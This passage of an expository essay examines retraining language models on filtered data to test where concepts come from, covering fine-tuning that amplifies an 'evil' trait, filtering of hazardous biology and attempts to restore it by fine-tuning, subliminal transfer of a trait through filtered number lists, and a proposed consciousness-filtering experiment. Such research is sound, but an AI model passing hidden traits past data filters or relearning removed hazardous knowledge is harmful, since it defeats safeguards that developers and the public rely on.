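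The largest concept-based test that included retraining looked at fine-tuning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) used models with 7 billion and 8 billion weights and four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained material such as bad medical advice or insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The researchers ranked the training examples by their estimated effect on a direction in the model's activity that represents "evil".

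Removing the top-ranked examples and fine-tuning again made the models' answers substantially less evil, as judged by another language model. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make them more evil than training on everything. For one model trained on insecure code, the evil score was near 1 per cent with all the examples and about ten times higher with only the selected ones. The concept-based ranking worked better than ordinary influence functions, which in one case traced an answer about violent revenge to text about tax relief and cooking.

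These experiments changed the data and measured the result, so they identify causes of the models' behaviour. But the models already had the "evil" direction before this fine-tuning, so the results show which examples strengthened the trait, not which pretraining documents first gave the models a concept of evil.

There is less evidence for pretraining. *GRASP* (2026) describes a method that predicts the effect of removing groups of documents. Its predictions did better than those of comparable methods when the researchers retrained models, but the paper warns that the largest models may behave differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does not claim that its attribution method can estimate causal influence across trillions of tokens.

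Chen and colleagues applied their formula to induction heads in OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The top-ranked text included alphabetical word lists, tables of monthly figures and code for web pages. Much of it was repetitive in a more abstract way than the text that mattered to the smallest Pythia model. They also tried features from a sparse autoencoder, which are closer to internal concepts than attention heads are. The top-ranked text was full of mathematical notation for one feature and line breaks for another. They did not retrain a model to check any of these rankings, so the lists show only that the method finds plausible text.

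Even a reliable ranking of documents would not show whether a concept depends on a whole body of text, because documents can replace one another. To test this, researchers need to remove all of the text and train the network again.

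## Removing the data and training again

Retraining without certain documents is the most direct test of whether a network needed them to form a concept. Biologists used to run much the same experiment on animals, and their arguments about what it proves also apply to networks.

### Animals raised alone

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the modern study of animal behaviour, argued that many behaviours are innate, based partly on isolation experiments. If a rat raised without seeing another rat build a nest still builds a normal one, it can't have learned how by watching.

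In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman published a long critique of Lorenz's theory. He pointed out that a rat raised alone can still handle food and carry things around its cage, and that this experience might matter. In one experiment he described, rats grew up with powdered food and nothing they could pick up. As adults they failed to build normal nests, even with plenty of material. So when an animal is raised in isolation, we have to ask what it was isolated from. If it still develops the behavior, the experiment shows only that it did not need whatever the experimenters withheld.

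Lorenz replied in a 1965 book, where he also warned that an isolated animal's failure at a task doesn't prove that animals normally learn the task. The animal may fail because poor conditions have harmed it.

If a concept forms in a network trained without certain documents, those documents weren't necessary for it, but others may have been. If the concept doesn't form, the filtering may have damaged the network's training more generally.

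Lehrman's question also applies to the most extreme kind of withholding. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes virtual worlds whose agents start with no language, no concept of self and minimal exposure to human text. It argues that any structure they develop is "necessarily emergent rather than inherited from human language priors". That is reasonable for language, but people design the worlds and the tasks, and a task that rewards agents for keeping track of one another could lead them to develop a human-like structure without any text.

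### Removing a grammatical construction

Linguists have used filtered corpora to study a similar question, whether a learner can learn a grammatical rule without seeing examples of it. In 2024 Patil and colleagues introduced Filtered Corpus Training. They removed sentences containing particular constructions from a corpus, trained transformers and an older type of network on the rest, and found that both handled the removed constructions surprisingly well.

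Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied one rare construction. English speakers can say "a beautiful five days", although "a" doesn't normally go with a plural noun. The construction appeared in 2,448 of the 11.5 million utterances in their corpus. Misra and Mahowald trained small transformers on the full corpus and on a version without those utterances, using three random starts for each. They replaced the removed utterances with extra copies of other text to keep the amount of training the same.

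They then tested the networks on about 2,000 examples that were not in the corpus. To get one right, a network had to score the correct phrase above all four of its broken versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Networks trained on the full corpus got about 70 per cent right, and those that had never seen the construction got 47 per cent.

Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 per cent, treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But all four use the same score for the correct phrase, so a network that scored the five phrases at random would put the correct one first 20 per cent of the time. The result of 47 per cent is well above both figures.

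The networks had apparently learned much of the construction from related ones. When Misra and Mahowald also removed phrases that treat a plural measurement as singular, such as "five miles is a long way to go", the probability the networks gave the missing construction fell by 36.5 per cent on average. Removing at least as much unrelated text had little effect, so having less data could not explain the drop. This is reconstruction from evidence that a search of the corpus for the construction itself would have missed.

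Misra and Mahowald also dealt with leakage, meaning relevant text that the filter misses. Their search had found 17 of 18 examples in a hand-checked sample, so a few probably remained in the corpus. To test whether these could matter, they replaced 300 examples in the original corpus with a scrambled form, such as "ninety whopping a pages". The networks barely learned the scrambled form, which suggests that 300 missed examples could not have produced the 47 per cent.

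Misra and Mahowald call their method "controlled rearing", which recalls the animal experiments. They measured the networks' preferences between phrases, so their results don't show whether the same internal pattern formed with and without the examples. A study of concepts would also need probes and steering.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers have since tried filtering on much larger models, mostly for safety. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models trained on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one.

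The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

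This result suggests a way to test whether a network lacks a concept. A model quickly relearns knowledge that has been suppressed, presumably because much of it is still in the weights. If a network trained on filtered data takes as long to learn a concept as it would to learn any new one, that is better evidence that the concept was absent than a failed probe.

Filtering worked better here than it did for the grammatical construction, probably because the questions often concerned the results of particular experiments, such as which mutations appeared in a laboratory. A network can't infer those results the way it can infer a grammatical pattern from related sentences. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in their prompt, so filtering had evidently removed the facts more thoroughly than the general biological concepts needed to understand them.

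In other experiments from February 2026, researchers removed medical text from the training data token by token and found that the filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, it worsened the prediction of medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing would have. So for medical knowledge at least, larger networks did not make up for the missing text by inferring more from the rest. We can't assume the same for concepts that ordinary conversation and fiction often imply.

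Post-training could also hide or undo the effects of a filter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining text about AI affects a model's behaviour, and that post-training reduces these effects but does not remove them. Researchers who filter a corpus should therefore test the network before and after post-training.

### Models trained only on old text

Another way to withhold a subject is to train a model only on text from before people wrote about it. Researchers have to train a new model for this because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, telling a modern model to act as if it lived in 1930 doesn't reliably remove what it has learned about later events.

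In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether it could write short programs in Python, a language invented about 60 years later, after seeing a few examples in its prompt. It managed only very simple ones. In one case, it was given a function that encoded a message by moving every letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Old mathematics books contained the idea of an inverse operation, so the model needed to learn only the notation from the prompt.

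Even a filter based on dates lets some later text through. A later edition of an old book may have a modern introduction, for example, and some documents carry the wrong date. An earlier version of Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-weight version learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to measure leakage. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text up to 1913, then asked it and similar models about historical events. They counted an answer as strictly correct if it gave the right year and accurate information not in the question.

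| Model | Correct on events before its cutoff | Correct on events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Talkie, after instruction training | 34.5% | 0.0% |

The low scores on later events do not show that the training data was free of later text. TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2 per cent of the events that its corpus was supposed to cover. If an event after 1913 had leaked in with as much coverage as an earlier one, the model would still have had about a 94 per cent chance of failing the question. The test for Talkie is more sensitive, but the model still missed about two thirds of the earlier events, and it contained knowledge of the United Nations despite scoring 0.0 per cent on later events. Failing a test is good evidence that a network lacks a concept only if networks that should have the concept usually pass.

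Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running periodicals. The library catalogue gave the year each series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

Old text isn't much use for studying concepts of consciousness, because people wrote about consciousness for centuries before 1930. But it could help test Anthropic's claim about a workspace, because the theory of a global workspace in the brain dates from the 1980s. If researchers found the same organisation in Talkie, we could be fairly sure it didn't come from articles about the theory.

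If researchers failed to find the concept in Talkie, the reason might be the quality of its training text, which comes from scanned pages and is full of errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on conventional machine transcriptions gave only 30 per cent of the performance of training on human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on web text. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, though leaving out questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models' training texts differ in subject matter and scanning errors as well as in date, so a difference between the models is hard to attribute to any one subject.

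### A model that has never read about consciousness

In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner suggested keeping an AI system from learning about consciousness and then testing how readily it grasped ideas that depend on inner experience, such as swapping bodies or surviving death. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) recounts a more recent proposal, which Sam Altman of OpenAI described on a podcast in 2023 and credited to the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The proposal is to train a language model on data that never mentions consciousness and see whether something like consciousness still emerges.

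The LessWrong proposal that followed Yudkowsky's allegory is to remove explicit discussion of consciousness and similar ideas from a corpus, then train a trillion-weight model on what remains. The model would copy most of the design of Kimi K2, a large open model from China. The proposal estimates that preparing the full corpus would cost about $1 million, on top of the $3 million to $30 million for computing. The first step would be a small experiment costing less than $100,000.

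One aim of the proposal is to explain a puzzling result about how models describe themselves. Researchers found that a model was more likely to claim to be conscious when they suppressed patterns associated with deception, and more likely to deny it when they strengthened those patterns. The model may be conscious and lying when it denies it, or it may have learned from human writing that almost anything able to hold a conversation is conscious, so that a denial resembles a lie whether or not it is one. A model trained without this background might show which explanation is right.

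But such a model wouldn't know what "conscious" means. One researcher already working on a similar project suggested testing for particular intuitions instead, such as whether the model treats it as meaningful to ask if two people looking at the same thing might see opposite colours. A model would be unlikely to guess such odd intuitions, and the questions need no special vocabulary.

Another suggested test is to give the model philosophical texts, such as Thomas Nagel's essay on what it is like to be a bat, and ask it whether they make sense. This test should come last, because the texts supply the information that the filter removed. The hazardous-biology models could use new information from a prompt, so a model that understood Nagel might only be using what it had just read.

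Deciding what to remove is also hard. Novels are full of people wondering, remembering and hiding what they feel. One critic pointed out that a filter strict enough to remove all this would change the corpus drastically, while a lighter one would leave much of the evidence in place. Another thought the answers would reveal more about what the filter removed and missed than about the model.

The right filter depends on which claim the experiment tests. The novels can stay in the training data if the claim is that models need explicit discussion of consciousness to form the concept. Testing whether models need descriptions of mental life requires removing the novels, along with most letters, biographies and jokes. A model trained on the remaining text might be too poor at language for anyone to interpret its answers.

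The suggested minimum sizes for the model are 30 billion and 70 billion weights. One of the proposers finds that models with about 7 billion weights seem to work one sentence at a time, while Kimi K2 seems to plan hundreds of words ahead. If a small model lacked the concept, it might have been too small to form it. But if a small model did form the concept, that would be enough to show that explicit discussion was unnecessary.

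Some evidence may come from smaller models soon. The researcher who suggested testing intuitions reported that they had trained models of about 3 billion weights and planned final models of about 8 billion. Most of their recent work had gone into the filters. They intended to publish the data and all the checkpoints, and worried that after a positive result someone would search the filtered corpus and find obvious discussions of consciousness.

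The authors and several readers also suggested filtering a different concept as a control. One reader thought filtering out "love" should be the first experiment. If love and consciousness came back to about the same extent, we would mostly learn how well networks reconstruct missing ideas. Hunger might be an even better control, because hardly anyone thinks a language model gets hungry. If a model reconstructed hunger from stories about kitchens and famines, its reconstruction of consciousness would need no special explanation either.

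### How much text a filter misses

Suppose a corpus contains 10 million documents that discuss consciousness. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of them leaves 10,000, and one that catches 99.99 per cent leaves 1,000. Two filters that each catch 99 per cent would together leave 1,000 if their mistakes were independent. In practice, both are likely to miss the same documents, such as a poem about waking up that contains none of the blocked words.

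Ten thousand documents would be only one in 300,000, far rarer than the construction that Misra and Mahowald removed. But their networks gained 23 percentage points from 2,448 utterances. Nobody knows whether a large network's concepts depend more on the number of relevant documents or on their share of the corpus.

Checking the filtered corpus by reading a random sample would take too long. With one relevant document in 300,000, a reader would need to read about 900,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A better test, suggested in the proposal, is to ask an independent person to try to slip documents about consciousness past the filter. If the true miss rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of the filter catching 3,000 planted documents in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Catching all of them would therefore be fairly good evidence that the filter misses less than 0.1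 per cent, provided the planted documents are as hard to spot as the real ones.

A stricter filter also removes more unrelated text. If it wrongly removes 1 per cent of the unrelated documents, that is about 30 million, three times the number of documents it was meant to remove. Any difference between the networks might then come from losing the unrelated text.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

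A filter that examines the meaning of each document can miss information carried in other ways. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues demonstrated what they called subliminal learning. They instructed one copy of a language model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that might refer to owls, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining numbers. The student then tended to choose the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

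We can see how this could happen in a simplified model with two weights, w, that answers a prompt x with the number w·x. The trait, a love of owls, is a change to the teacher's weights, which are now (0, 1), while the student's are (0, 0). The question about owls is (0, 1), so the teacher answers 1 and the student 0. A prompt about numbers is (1, 0.5), to which the teacher answers 0.5. Training the student by gradient descent until it gives the same answer to the number prompt changes its weights to (0.4, 0.2). This raises its answer to the owl question from 0 to 0.2, although it never trained on that question. Other number prompts would push its weights in other directions and could bring them closer to the teacher's.

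This works because the second weight has the same function in both models. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, whose weights don't correspond in this way. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to be a serious problem for a network that starts from its own random weights, even if its pretraining corpus contains text written by ChatGPT.

It could matter if researchers train a filtered and an unfiltered network from the same starting weights, as a careful comparison requires, and then use the unfiltered network to write post-training examples for the filtered one. They can avoid the risk by not using the unfiltered network in this way.

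Text from another model can still influence a network in more ordinary ways. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge replies from Talkie, their 1930 model, during post-training, and an early version began to answer in listicles. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by limiting each training reply to words from a historical source document, plus a few function words. A model trained on a corpus with no mention of consciousness would need similar protection.

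### How far a result should change our minds

When a network is retrained without the explicit documents about a concept, the concept's return and its absence are seldom equally good evidence. Suppose we think the network is as likely to need those documents to form the concept as not to need them. The table uses invented probabilities for three versions of the experiment.

| Experiment | Chance of return if the documents are needed | Chance of return if they aren't | If it returns, probability that they aren't needed | If it doesn't, probability that they are needed |
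|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful filter, small network | 5% | 60% | 92% | 70% |
| Leaky filter, small network | 40% | 70% | 64% | 67% |
| Careful filter, large network, sensitive test | 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

In the first row, if the concept returns, the probability that it did not need the documents is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or 92 per cent. If it is absent, the probability that it did need them is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or 70 per cent. Absence is weaker evidence because the concept fails to appear in a small network 40 per cent of the time even when it does not need the documents.

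If the filter misses some documents, the concept often returns because of them, so its return is much weaker evidence. Its absence is then slightly more informative than its return, though neither is very good evidence. Only the third experiment gives a strong answer either way.

Retraining gives much weaker evidence about whether the network is conscious than about where the concept came from. Suppose the probability that it is conscious starts at 10 per cent. Suppose also that a conscious network would form the concept 60 per cent of the time, and that one that isn't conscious would reconstruct it from novels and conversation 50 per cent of the time. If the concept returns, the probability of consciousness rises only to 11.8 per cent, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 8.2 per cent. A human who had never read or heard about consciousness might not talk about it either.

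The hunger control could change this. If networks almost never reconstructed the concept of hunger, we might estimate only a 5 per cent chance of a network reconstructing the concept of consciousness from text. The concept's return would then raise the probability that the network is conscious from 10 to 57 per cent. But this assumes that the remaining text contains about as much indirect evidence for the concept of hunger as for the concept of consciousness, which researchers would have to check.

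### A sound design

A good first experiment would use many small networks instead of one large one. It might look like this, with five random starting points for each corpus:

| Corpus | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Complete | 5 |
| 90%, 99% or about 99.9% of consciousness documents removed | 15 |
| 90%, 99% or about 99.9% of hunger documents removed | 15 |
| Other documents removed at random, matched to the largest consciousness removal | 5 |

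Every network should train on the same number of tokens. The documents removed at random should match the length, genre and difficulty of the discarded documents, including those discarded by mistake. Training a network with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations by the usual estimate. All 40 runs together would take about a quarter of the computation used to train the largest Pythia model. Researchers could then repeat the most informative comparisons with larger networks.

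Removing the relevant documents in three stages helps to detect leakage. Suppose the concept scores 0.8 with the complete corpus. If it scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 after the three removals, it may well disappear once any relevant documents still in the corpus are gone. If it scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, those remaining documents probably aren't supporting it.

Scores that stay at 0.8 throughout are harder to interpret. The network may not need the documents, or, as in the earlier invented example, it may need only 1,000 of them when 10,000 remain. Checkpoints can help distinguish these cases. If the concept depends on reading a fixed number of relevant documents, it should form about ten times later each time researchers remove nine tenths of the remaining ones.

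Researchers should also decide before training what counts as "absent". They could combine a probe with a steering test and require both to succeed in nearly every network trained on the complete corpus. They might then call the concept absent if the 95 per cent confidence interval for its score lies entirely below a tenth of the score with the complete corpus, present if it lies entirely above half that score, and undecided otherwise.

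One sceptic of the consciousness experiment called it "a moving goalpost waiting to happen", because people who dislike the result can always find another document that the researchers should have removed or another test that the network should have passed. Publishing the filter, the tests and the thresholds in advance would make that harder. If the concept appears to be absent, the researchers can teach it to the filtered networks and measure how long they take to learn it. They can compare this with how long the hunger-filtered networks take to learn about hunger, and with how long a network takes to recover a concept that researchers have only suppressed.
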